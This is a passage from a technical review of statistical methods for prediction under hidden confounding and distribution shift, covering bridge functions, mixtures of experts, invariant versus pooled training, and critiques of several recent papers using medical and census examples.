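An eigendecomposition splits a matrix into this form. Here the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.3, and the rows of G are (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.6). So if there are two groups, one has an 80% risk and 10% of its members live in the region, and the other has a 30% risk and 60% of its members live there.

The other steps are linear equations of the kind that BBSE solves:

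1. Find p(u|x), the mix of groups behind each record. If 35% of all patients with some record live in the region, then 0.35 = 0.1(1 − s) + 0.6s, so a share s = 50% of them belong to the second group.
2. Find the growth factors q(u)/p(u) from the change in how common each record is between P and Q.
3. Find p(y|x,u) from the differences in risk between patients who have the same record but different proxy values.
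4. Put these into the adjustment formula.

The team never learns what the groups are. The second might be patients without a regular doctor, or something nobody has thought of. The team doesn't need to know, because the formula sums over all the groups.

However, the calculation is sensitive to noise. If the first row of the table had, by chance, contained ten fewer healthy patients, with the totals for visits and for the region unchanged, the estimate of the higher risk would be 91% instead of 80%.

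The method also relies on strong assumptions. Within each group, the proxy must be unrelated to the record, the note and the disease, which would not hold if the region has polluted air that makes people ill. The note must capture everything in the record that bears on the disease, so the method fails if a doctor overlooks a relevant blood result. The team also has to know the number of groups, and the proxy needs at least that many values. Among patients with the same note, risk must differ between groups, because otherwise the eigenvalues coincide and G is no longer unique. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concede that such assumptions usually can't be tested, because nobody observes U.

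For continuous data, they mostly used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each case into a guess about its group and then tries to reconstruct the case. In their 2022 simulation, the autoencoder helped only when its structure matched the assumed causal graph. An autoencoder without that structure had an AUROC of 0.673 in the target, slightly below the source model's 0.686. A continuous version of the eigendecomposition did worse than the source model when the proxy was very noisy.

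### Bridge functions

Tsai and colleagues avoid estimating the groups. They look for a function h(w,c), called a bridge function, that turns the distribution of the proxy into a prediction of the label:

E_p[Y|c,x] = Σ_w h(w,c) p(w|c,x).

Everything in this equation except h is observable in the source. In the example above, 47.5% of the patients with a visit live in the region and 42.5% are sick. Of those without a visit, 26.7% live in the region and 63.3% are sick. This gives two equations:

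0.425 = 0.525 h(elsewhere) + 0.475 h(region)

0.633 = 0.733 h(elsewhere) + 0.267 h(region)

The solution is h(elsewhere) = 0.9 and h(region) = −0.1. The values of h can be negative because they don't have to be probabilities; they only have to give the right answer on average.

The bridge also works at hospital Q, for the following reason. Both sides of the defining equation are averages over the hidden groups, with the same weights p(u|c,x):

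Σᵤ E[Y|c,u] p(u|c,x) = Σᵤ [Σ_w h(w,c) p(w|u)] p(u|c,x).

If the weights vary enough from one record to another, the two sides can agree for every record only if they agree within every group:

E[Y|c,u] = Σ_w h(w,c) p(w|u).

Both sides of this last equation are conditional on u, so a latent shift doesn't change them. The prediction for the target is therefore

E_q[Y|x] = Σ h(w,c) q(w,c|x),

summed over all values of w and c. Suppose that 58% of the patients at Q with a visit and this note live in the region. Their risk is 0.42 × 0.9 − 0.58 × 0.1 = 32%. The eigendecomposition gives the same answer, since a 58% share means that 96% of these patients belong to the low-risk group.

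That calculation uses the share of patients at Q who live in the region, so the team needs proxies there as well as concepts. But U can be continuous, and the team doesn't have to know how many values it takes. The condition that the weights vary enough is called completeness, and nobody can check it directly. The conditions on the proxy and the concept are the same as before.

Without concepts, several source environments can provide the variation. The bridge is now a function m(w,x), and it has to satisfy

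E_r[Y|x] = Σ_w m(w,x) p_r(w|x)

in every source environment r. If U has k values, the team needs at least k environments and a proxy with at least k values, and the environments must differ enough in their mix of groups.

Tsai and colleagues prove by counterexample that no finite number of environments is enough if U is continuous. Let U be a point on a circle, from −π to π, and for some input let its density in environment r be (1 + cos(ru))/2π. Suppose a candidate bridge function is wrong by cos((k + 1)u) for people at u. In environments 1 to k these errors average to zero, so the bridge fits all the data perfectly. In environment k + 1 the average error is 0.5. Errors that oscillate this fast are unlikely in practice, and Tsai and colleagues expect more environments to reduce the error if the functions involved are smooth.

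They tested the multi-source version on data from the 2022 simulation, with three source environments in each task. The table gives the AUROC in the target.

| Task | Pooled training | Bridge function | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| 3 | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

The version with concepts also kept its error low in a regression task on small images of shapes, where the hidden variable was the angle of rotation.

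The most realistic test used chest X-rays. The models predicted whether the radiologist had found nothing abnormal, and the researchers resampled the patients to change how this outcome was related to sex. The proxy was the patient's age, and the concept was a numerical summary of the radiologist's report. With concepts, the method recovered much of the accuracy lost to the shift. With two source environments instead of concepts, it barely beat pooled training and did no better than similar models that used only source data. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the environments may have been too few or too similar.

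The success with concepts is less impressive than it looks, because the labels came from the radiologists' reports, which were also available to the method for the target patients. A hospital with those reports could probably extract the labels from them directly.

### A mixture of experts

Concepts are hard to find, and target data often lack the proxy. Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, get by with a single proxy in the source. Their method starts from the factorization

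p(w|x) = Σᵤ p(w|u) p(u|x),

which holds if the proxy is unrelated to the input within each group. A neural network estimates p(u|x) and a table of numbers represents p(w|u). The method trains both together to predict the proxy from the input, adding groups until the predictions stop improving.

Many factorizations usually fit equally well. Suppose that the share of patients living in the region ranges from 15% to 55%, depending on the record. The groups' shares could be 15% and 55%, with some records belonging purely to one group, or 10% and 60%, with every record a mixture. To choose, Prashant and colleagues assume weak overlap: for every group there is some record whose owners belong to it with probability at least η, where η is above one half. They prove that the error in p(u|x) is then at most a constant times

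(1 − η)/(2η − 1).

This fraction is 0.01 for η = 0.99, 0.125 for η = 0.9 and 0.5 for η = 0.75. If η = 1, the factorization is unique up to the names of the groups. Training includes a penalty that favours the least extreme groups that fit the data, here 15% and 55%. If the truth is 10% and 60%, p(u|x) is wrong by up to 10 percentage points.

The next stage trains one predictor, or expert, for each group. The experts share all but their last layer. The full model is

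p(y|x) = Σᵤ p(u|x) p(y|x,u),

where p(u|x) is the "gate" that decides how much each expert counts. Under a latent shift only the gate changes. When the model goes into use, BBSE estimates the growth factors q(u)/p(u) from a batch of target inputs, and the method multiplies the gate by these factors and rescales. Training needs no target data, but the adjustment has to wait for that batch.

When there are several source environments and no proxy, the environment serves as the proxy, because the hospital a record came from also gives some information about the patient's group.

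Prashant and colleagues defend weak overlap by proving that η approaches 1 as the number of input variables grows, provided that each variable adds information about U. Under that condition, however, a long enough record will reveal the group of almost every patient, and a perfect source model then needs no correction. The method could still help in practice, because a real model may learn little about a group that is rare in the source.

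On artificial data with three groups, the method's accuracy was 0.896 with a proxy, compared with 0.484 for pooled training. With several sources, the accuracies were 0.811 and 0.466. The researchers gave the groups very different relations between input and label, and in the proxy task the smallest group grew from 15% of the source to 70% of the target.

They also ran five tasks on US census survey data:

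| Task | Hidden variable | Accuracy, pooled | Accuracy, mixture | AUROC, pooled | AUROC, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | 0.670 | 0.709 | 0.626 | 0.718 |
| Income | State | 0.805 | 0.883 | 0.810 | 0.849 |
| Same address a year ago | State | 0.755 | 0.758 | 0.691 | 0.704 |
| Public health insurance | Age | 0.776 | 0.809 | 0.736 | 0.742 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | State | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.534 | 0.652 |

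The mixture beat pooled training in all ten comparisons, but only slightly in both comparisons for the address task and in AUROC for health insurance.

The tests also favoured the method. The researchers created the hidden variables by removing variables that the survey had recorded. In the employment, insurance and commuting tasks, one group made up 95% of the source and 5% of the target, an extreme change. For income and address, the researchers chose Puerto Rico and South Dakota because models trained on California did especially badly there. The proxies for insurance and commuting were synthetic copies of the hidden variable, correct 80% and 95% of the time, so they met the independence assumption by construction.

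Only the employment task used real proxies, which were public insurance coverage and independent living. These probably violate the assumption, since public insurance in the United States often depends on income, and therefore on having a job, even among people with the same disability status. The method still gained 4 points of accuracy and 0.09 of AUROC, which is some evidence that it tolerates imperfect proxies. But another method, V-REx, which was given the true disability status during training, was within a point of it in accuracy.

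Prashant and colleagues also compared their method with the bridge function of Tsai and colleagues, which did worse on all four census tasks where it could run. The comparison is weak evidence against bridge functions, because they need both a proxy and several environments when there are no concepts, and the researchers filled in whichever was missing with random noise. Memory limits also restricted the bridge function to 5,000 training examples per task, while the mixture had up to 170,000. That limit is a real drawback of the kernel version, whose running time grows with the cube of the sample size.

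### When the proxy can't tell groups apart

All the methods so far fail if two groups with different risks have the same distribution of proxies. For example, home region may distinguish rich patients from poor ones, but not poor patients with a regular doctor from poor patients without one. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, by Rahiminasab and colleagues (March 2026), gives the example of an expert who grades drone manufacturers too crudely to distinguish some of them.

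The paper puts all values of U with the same p(w|u) into one "latent equivalent class". The proxy can track the classes but can't distinguish values within a class. The paper proposes finding source environments that mix the classes in different proportions. For a given input, these proportions form a table with a row for each environment and a column for each class. If the rank of this table equals the number of classes, the target's proportions are a weighted sum of the rows. Applying the same weights to the environments' predictions gives a unique prediction for the target.

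A unique prediction can still be wrong. Suppose rich patients have a 10% risk, poor patients with a regular doctor 30%, and poor patients without one 60%, but the proxy only separates rich from poor.

| | Rich | Poor, with doctor | Poor, no doctor | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Source 2 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 38% |
| Target | 20% | 0% | 80% | 50% |

The sources mix rich and poor in different proportions, so the rank condition holds. The target has the same split between rich and poor as source 2, so the method predicts 38%. The true risk is 50%, and even unlimited data from these two sources would not reveal the error. Rahiminasab and colleagues list differences in outcome within a class among the cases where their approach fails. A team that uses it has to assume either that such differences are small or that the mix within each class stays the same.

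Their practical method combines the theorem with expert labelling. It starts with 35 examples from each of two source environments, then repeatedly picks five more cases where its estimate of the proxy is least certain. An expert supplies the proxy for all five and the label for two. The method then uses the labelled target cases to adjust the bridge function. The table gives the mean squared error under the largest shift in each data set.

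| Data set | Pooled training with a few target labels | Bridge function of Tsai and colleagues | New method | Trained on all target samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Artificial, discrete proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| Images of shapes | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Premature infants | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| US census survey | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

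On the artificial data with a discrete proxy, the mixture of experts had an error of 0.473. Under the smallest shifts, a simpler method beat the new one on three of the five data sets.

The bridge function and the mixture of experts received no target labels, so pooled training with a few target labels is the fairer comparison. The outcomes and proxies were synthetic even in the infant and census data. More importantly, the tests don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The discrete proxy sorted U into four classes, which two source environments cannot separate, and the outcome varied within each class. The continuous proxies were worse in both respects. The results are therefore evidence for the practical method with target labels, but not for the claim that diverse environments can make up for a poor proxy.

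### A few labels from the target

Labels from the target are useful whatever kind of shift has occurred. At hospital Q in the previous section, the true risk is 31% after an emergency visit and 43% without one. If the team randomly chose 100 patients there and found out who was sick, it could estimate the two risks with standard errors of about 6 and 7 percentage points. Adjusting for U using 1,000 patients at P is hardly more precise, even if P has recorded U and the growth factors are exactly right. The 100 labels would also show that the source model's figures of 60% and 12% were badly wrong, though they probably couldn't settle which group was at greater risk.

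The comparison is less favourable with a realistic record, because 100 labels are too few to fit a new model to dozens of variables. The team has to combine the labels with what it learned at P. One option is to add context that the table leaves out. The developer can write out each row of census data as text, add a description of the state it comes from, and use a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The developer then trains a small model on the embeddings and adjusts it with the target labels. The embedding may reflect general knowledge about, say, Puerto Rico's labour market that is not in the table. This method requires no proxy and no assumption about groups, but the developer can only tell from the target labels whether the added knowledge helps.

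Sometimes correcting for a confounder requires new labels. In their third task, Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether members of the Canadian parliament were Liberals or Conservatives from their speeches. The confounder was whether the member's party was in government, since governing and opposition parties talk differently whatever their politics. The Liberals governed during the 36th parliament, which supplied the training data, and the Conservatives governed during the 39th. Every Liberal in the training data was therefore in government, so a classifier trained on those speeches alone could not separate how Liberals talk from how governing parties talk.

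The researchers added labelled members of the 39th parliament to the training data one at a time. With five new members, the best approach was to discard most of the old data and keep equal numbers of each combination of party and government status. This beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. By 58 new members, the adjusted model was performing better than this approach.

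## Relying on stable relations or using all the data

Most of the corrections described so far need data from the target. A company that sells a diagnostic model to unfamiliar hospitals has data only from its training environments, and it must decide which relations in that data to rely on. Some researchers keep only the relations that hold in every environment. Their opponents pool all the data and train the model on every input, using whatever predicts best.

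### The case for stable relations

This view builds on the causal principle described earlier, that the mechanism turning causes into effects need not change when other things do. If the inputs include every direct cause of the label, a model that uses only those causes should work in any hospital. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms. If the new patients have different skin tones, one symptom may look different in them, and a model that relies on it will make mistakes that a model using only the causes would avoid. An invariant predictor can also use the second symptom if it is as reliable as the causes, but the developer may not know whether it is.

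*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) repeats the view that models using every input are less robust under shift. It adds that these models can't answer what-if questions, such as what would happen if a patient stopped smoking.

The formal argument is a worst-case guarantee. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state it before putting it to the test:

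θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and Q ranges over every distribution that can result from setting the inputs to arbitrary values while the label's mechanism stays the same. Of all models, the causal one has the smallest worst-case error over these distributions. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance, since a model can do well on average in twelve hospitals and fail in a thirteenth.

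A small example shows why the guarantee holds. Suppose the severity of a disease, y, equals a patient's exposure x₁ plus random variation with variance 1. A blood reading x₂ equals y plus measurement error, whose variance c depends on the hospital's analyser. Predicting severity as (1 − w)x₁ + wx₂ gives a mean squared error of

(1 − w)² + w²c.

With w = 0, the model ignores the reading and its error is 1 in every hospital. With any other w, a bad enough analyser can make the error arbitrarily large.

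The guarantee no longer holds if the inputs omit a direct cause of the label, such as a hidden confounder, or if the mechanism that produces the label changes.

### What each method minimizes

Developers seldom know the causal structure, so several methods try to find stable relations by comparing training environments. Let R_e be a model's average loss in environment e.

- **Pooled training (ERM)** minimizes the sum of R_e over all environments, with larger environments counting for more.
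- **Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the largest R_e.
- **V-REx** (variance risk extrapolation) minimizes the sum of R_e plus β times the variance of R_e across environments.
- **Invariant risk minimization (IRM)** splits the model into a representation φ, which summarizes the input, and a final classifier. It minimizes the sum of R_e on the condition that one final classifier is the best possible in every environment at once.

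Suppose there are two equally large training hospitals, whose analysers have error variances of 1 and 3. In the first, the best weight on the reading is 1/2, and in the second it is 1/4. No single classifier that uses the reading is best in both, so IRM drops it. These are the errors each method would reach with unlimited data:

| Method | Weight on reading | Training, c = 1 | Training, c = 3 | New, c = 2 | New, c = 20 |
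|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Group DRO | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1.81 |
| V-REx, β = 100 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| IRM | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pooled training beats IRM in any new hospital whose analyser has an error variance below 5, a value far higher than any in the training data. Above 5, pooled training does worse than IRM, and there is no limit to how much worse it can do. Group DRO protects only against the worst case among the training hospitals, and a new hospital could be worse.

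### The case for using everything

Supporters of pooled training think the guarantee sacrifices too much accuracy to protect against shifts that seldom happen. Symptoms, for example, are often the best evidence of a disease, and a model that ignores them is less accurate in every setting. Nastl and Hardt advise that practitioners "might as well train the best possible model on all available features". They also cite a 2020 comparison on images, in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method designed for new environments systematically beat pooled training.

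Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariance methods often underperform on realistic data. The available environments usually don't determine which inputs are invariant. Even when they do, those inputs may predict poorly in the particular setting where the model is used.

### Sixteen tasks from health, work and politics

Nastl and Hardt tested the causal argument on 16 classification tasks with tabular data, 14 of them from the TableShift benchmark. For each task, they sorted the inputs by hand, drawing on published research. The diabetes task had 25 inputs and used racial groups as environments. Four inputs counted as causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. A wider "arguably causal" set contained 17 inputs, including those four and others such as obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but which people also change after a diagnosis. Six inputs were effects of diabetes,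 including high blood pressure and heart disease.

They trained a wide range of models on each set of inputs, with 50 tuning trials per method, and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models with every input were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, inside and outside the training setting. Models with the arguably causal inputs fell in between, up to error bars. Adding effects of the label to the causal inputs also improved accuracy in new settings. IRM and V-REx typically performed within the range of ordinary models trained on the causal or arguably causal inputs. Algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed to run or did no better than selecting the inputs by hand.

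The causal sets were sometimes tiny. For hospital mortality, they contained five of 7,491 inputs, so their less accurate predictions are unsurprising. But models with every input also lost less accuracy when moved to a new setting, again up to error bars. This is more damaging, because if causal relations were as stable as the theory assumes, models built on them should at least have had the smaller drop.

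The size of the effect varied between tasks. For diabetes, the choice of inputs changed accuracy in the new setting by no more than about a percentage point.

These tests measure accuracy under shifts that happened to be in the data, so they cannot refute a guarantee about the worst possible shift, and Nastl and Hardt don't say that they do. They argue that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, so supporters of causal methods should produce real data sets where the methods succeed. Some evidence comes from work that looks at the worst environment instead of the average. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that its invariance method beat every baseline on accuracy in the worst environment but was only competitive on average.

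### Whether the causal inputs were stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They examined income, public health insurance and voting, three of the tasks where causal inputs did worst. They found that many of the inputs labelled causal had the largest concept shifts, including race and place of birth for income, and age and difficulty seeing for health insurance. Many non-causal inputs had almost none. The theory predicts the opposite, so they concluded that either the labelling was wrong or unmeasured confounders distorted the relations.

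They also built an artificial case in which causal inputs win. The label follows

y = ax + s·(b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …) + noise,

where x is the "causal" input and the r's are the others. In training, s = 1. With s = 1 in the new setting as well, the model with all inputs did better. With s = −1, the model with x alone did better.

The formula also shows when dropping the r's is better than keeping them. Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1, the squared b's add up to 1 and the noise has variance 1. Keeping the r's gives a squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², and dropping them gives 1 + s². Dropping them therefore helps only if s is below 1/2, meaning the relation has lost more than half its strength. Because y depends directly on the r's in this formula, they are causes too, so the example is about stable and unstable inputs, whatever their causal role.

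Machlanski and colleagues make a fair case that the 16 tasks did not test truly invariant mechanisms. But most of the practical problem remains, because if careful researchers using the published literature can't pick out the stable causes, a hospital supplier probably can't either. Measuring concept shift for each input first would help, but that takes labels from several environments, and an input that was stable across those may still change in the next one.

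### Hidden confounding as the explanation

Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounding explains both why pooled training rivals the specialized methods and why non-causal inputs help. Their paper appeared in May 2025 and then at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

Their argument uses mutual information. I(A;B) is the average number of bits that A reveals about B, and I(A;B|C) is the same quantity for someone who already knows C. Let E be the environment, φ the model's representation of the input and Ŷ its prediction. Then

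I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ) + ½[I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|φ)] + ½[I(φ;E) − I(φ;E|Y)].

The left side is the "predictive information", or how much information the prediction contains about the label. The first term on the right is the information the representation contains about the label within an environment, which Reddy and colleagues call conditional informativeness. The second, the residual, is the information about the label that is in the representation but not in the prediction. The first bracket is label shift minus concept shift. The last bracket is the shift in the representation minus its shift within each class, which they call variation.

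The proof is short. The prediction depends only on φ, so I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ). The chain rule for mutual information gives I(φ;Y) in two forms:

I(φ;Y) = I(φ;Y|E) + I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|φ)

I(φ;Y) = I(φ;Y|E) + I(φ;E) − I(φ;E|Y)

Averaging the two gives the decomposition.

Their main theorem adds a hidden confounder U, whose distribution differs between environments. If the inputs also cause the label, they claim that

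I(φ;E) ≤ I(φ;E|Y) and I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;E|φ).

The first inequality is supposed to hold because learning Y makes its separate causes informative about each other, which opens an extra path from φ to E. The second is supposed to hold because knowing φ partly blocks the path from E to Y. If the label causes the inputs, both inequalities turn round. In either case, one inequality gives an upper limit on the predictive information and the other gives an equal lower limit, which leaves

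I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ).

No shift terms remain. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn what is specific to each environment, not only what is invariant. They see this as a justification for the mixture of experts that Prashant and colleagues proposed.

### Where the proof fails

The decomposition is correct, but the theorem is not. By the chain rule,

I(φ;E|Y) + I(Y;E) = I(φ;E) + I(Y;E|φ),

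since both sides equal the total information that φ and Y together carry about E. The two brackets in the decomposition are therefore always equal. The theorem needs one to be at least zero and the other at most zero, which can happen only if both are exactly zero. A causal graph can tell you that two variables may be dependent, but it doesn't say which of two dependences is stronger.

Suppose there are two equally likely environments, in which U = 1 has probability 0.1 and 0.9, X equals U, and Y differs from X 1% of the time. X carries 0.53 bits of information about the environment, but only 0.02 bits once Y is known, because Y already provides nearly all of that information. The first inequality therefore fails by a wide margin here.

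In this case U arguably has no influence of its own, since X reveals it completely. The emergency department example from earlier does have a hidden confounder, namely whether a patient has a regular doctor. With hospitals P and Q equally likely, label shift is 0.014 bits and concept shift is 0.072, so the second inequality fails. The record provides 0.080 bits of information about the disease if the patient's hospital is known, but only 0.023 if it isn't. The difference is exactly the harm done by hidden confounding, and under the theorem it should be zero.

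Even a correct version would have two problems. Conditional informativeness describes a predictor that uses the relations in the current environment, and nobody has learned those for a hospital outside the training data. Predictive information also differs from accuracy. As Reddy and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix, a classifier that always gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question has maximum predictive information and zero accuracy. Hidden confounding can produce this kind of reversal, as it did at hospital Q.

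The preprint's error recurs in two later works by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues. Their slides for ICLR 2026, *When Shifts Happen*, repeat both inequalities and the theorem. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a follow-up on combining many weak models, starts from the same formula.

### The measured shifts

The preprint also reports measurements of each kind of shift in eight real data sets. The last column below, which is not from the preprint, gives the concept shift that the chain rule implies if the other three figures are right.

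| Data set | Input shift within classes | Label shift | Input shift | Concept shift, reported | Concept shift, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 0.107 | 0.068 | 0.097 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 0.126 | 0.030 | 0.108 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.168 | 0.075 | 0.147 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public health insurance | 0.231 | 0.412 | 0.222 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 0.117 | 0.019 | 0.114 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
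| Diabetes | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.022 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.037 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments (school exercises) | 0.293 | 0.260 | 0.306 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Seven of the eight reported concept shifts are impossible, because a yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit, so nothing can reveal 2 bits about it. The estimator is the likely cause. The code that Reddy and colleagues released uses the NPEET toolbox, whose nearest-neighbour method suits continuous measurements, but census and health surveys consist largely of categories. The implied values are also rough, because they are calculated from figures that the same toolbox produced.

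All four shifts can occur without hidden confounding, though Reddy and colleagues take their joint presence as a sign of it. For example, states differ in their populations and in their eligibility rules for food stamps, which change the label directly. The researchers also used the language model GPT-4o to generate possible hidden confounders. The output included plausible ones, such as local economic conditions, but the prompt required the model to provide some.

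In most of the data sets, input shift and input shift within classes are close to each other, which is consistent with the theorem. This is weak support, because where both shifts are small, they can't differ by much, so the shift terms nearly cancel whether or not there is a confounder.

### Accuracies with fewer and more inputs

The accuracy results don't depend on the theorem. Reddy and colleagues trained five methods on the input sets that Nastl and Hardt had chosen, and averaged over the eight data sets. These are the percentages from the ICLR slides, which match the preprint:

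| Method | Inside: causal | Inside: arguably causal | Inside: all | Outside: causal | Outside: arguably causal | Outside: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 54.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

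XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the ordinary neural network both use pooled training. An online summary of the published paper by Reddy and colleagues gives different figures for XGBoost outside the training setting, but they follow the same pattern: 64.4% with causal inputs, 72.8% with arguably causal inputs and 72.9% with all inputs.

Nearly all of the gain outside the training setting comes from moving to the arguably causal inputs. Adding the remaining inputs helped XGBoost by 0.3 points and IRM by 1.9, and made the other three methods slightly worse. So the table is better evidence for including many plausible causes than for using every input.

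It is also a poor test of invariance methods. The averages come from five random hyperparameter settings for each method, with no tuning. When the methods were tuned on five of the data sets, the neural network reached 80.9% accuracy in new settings, Group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. But on each of the income, food stamps and unemployment data sets, tuned IRM had the same accuracy to two decimal places in all five runs, as would a model that gives everyone the same answer. On diabetes, its accuracy in the new setting averaged 43.5%, with a standard deviation of 32 points. These results look like training failures, so they are weak evidence of how a working invariant predictor would do.

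As further evidence, Reddy and colleagues report that conditional informativeness usually rose when extra inputs improved accuracy. For XGBoost, it moved in the expected direction in 89% of comparisons. But extra inputs can never reduce the information available within an environment, and they usually improve accuracy, so conditional informativeness and accuracy would tend to rise together even without a confounder.

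### How an extra input can stand in for the confounder

Despite these objections, an input that neither causes the label nor results from it can carry information about U, and using it can reduce concept shift.

Suppose the record in the emergency department example also includes each patient's questionnaire answer about whether they have a regular doctor, and that 90% of patients in each group answer correctly. The company trains the model on data from hospital P, and the model is then used at hospital Q, where far more patients lack a regular doctor.

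| | Without the questionnaire | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept shift between P and Q | 0.072 bits | 0.020 bits |
| Average error in the predicted risk at Q | 29 points | 17 points |
| Accuracy at Q | 43% | 62% |
| AUROC at Q | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The best possible accuracy at Q without the questionnaire was 64%, so adding it nearly closes the accuracy gap without any data from Q. But it barely improves the ranking, which stays worse than chance. Among people who give the same answer, the model still treats an emergency visit as a bad sign, because at P many of those who report having no regular doctor actually have one.

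Reddy and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data in which the label rises with the input but falls steeply as U rises, and U raises the input. Models given only the input learned that the label falls as the input rises, and so did IRM, V-REx and Group DRO. A linear model recovered the right direction when it was given summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and quantiles. In a new hospital, this would require a batch of unlabelled records. Adding inputs caused by U worked better, and the error kept falling as their number rose to 20.

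Such an input can create concept shift, although they also claim to prove that it always reduces it. Suppose people fall ill if they have exactly one of two hidden traits, A and B, and that in every place half of people have B, whether or not they have A. Then half of the population is ill however common A is, so there is no concept shift. If a developer now records B, the risk for people without B equals the share who have A. If that share is 10% in one place and 90% in another, recording B creates a large concept shift.

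Whether an extra input helps therefore depends on what it measures. The questionnaire helps because it tracks what changes between settings. An input that tracks only the local analyser or filing system would risk making the classifier less accurate in a new setting.

### When pooling is enough

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that pooled training often finds an invariant predictor by itself. They prove this for linear models when the causal relation between inputs and label is the same everywhere and there are no confounders. The result also requires that no input is an effect of the label. In their own example, which has the same structure as the blood reading example above, one input is an effect of the label, and pooled training gives it weight.

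They also argue that bigger differences between training environments help. In their artificial data, the error variance of the reading runs from 1 to 3 across three environments, or from 1 to 30 across thirty. The exact weight that pooled training puts on the reading is 0.33 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The higher average noise causes this drop, not the bigger differences, since thirty hospitals that all had an error variance of 15.5 would also give a weight of 0.06.

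Their general theorem can't be right as stated, because it covers "any estimate", including one that ignores the data. With 100 environments, it can imply with 95% confidence that any model makes noticeable errors in at most about 12% of them. But a model that always answers 0 when the right answer is always 1 makes noticeable errors in every environment.

More useful is the work of Kostin and colleagues on a developer who has plenty of source data and a few labels from the target. Suppose causal knowledge narrows the choice to a handful of candidate sets of inputs. The developer trains a model on each set with source data and uses the target labels to choose between them. Let Δ be the gap in target error between the best candidate and the next. For linear regression, about

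log(number of candidates) / Δ

labels are enough, up to a constant factor, provided that the source data are plentiful and the inputs don't shift too much. They also proved that with far fewer labels, no method can reliably choose the better candidate. Ordinary cross-validation may need on the order of 1/Δ² labels. For a gap of 0.01, that is the difference between hundreds and tens of thousands.

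In the blood reading example, the pooled model has an error of 2.67 on a new analyser with c = 20, compared with 1 for the causal model. The hospital would detect a gap that wide after collecting a modest number of labels. At c = 5 the two models have the same error, so the hospital could use either. Causal knowledge is therefore valuable when the shift is large, but the need for it is also easy to detect in that case.

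Pooling also requires deciding how much data to take from each place. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that training proportions that differ from the target's can improve performance, even if training on one group doesn't improve predictions for another. Suppose 90% of target patients belong to one group and 10% to another, and the model's error on each group is inversely proportional to the number of training examples from it. With 1,000 examples, matching the target's proportions means taking 900 and 100. Taking 750 and 250 instead makes the total error 20% lower, because the extra 150 examples reduce the small group's contribution to the error by more than removing them increases the large group's.

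### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of system, change how developers use the data in tables. Each is a neural network trained on a vast number of artificial prediction tasks. Given a table of labelled examples, it predicts the labels of new rows without further training. TabPFN is the best-known family of these models.

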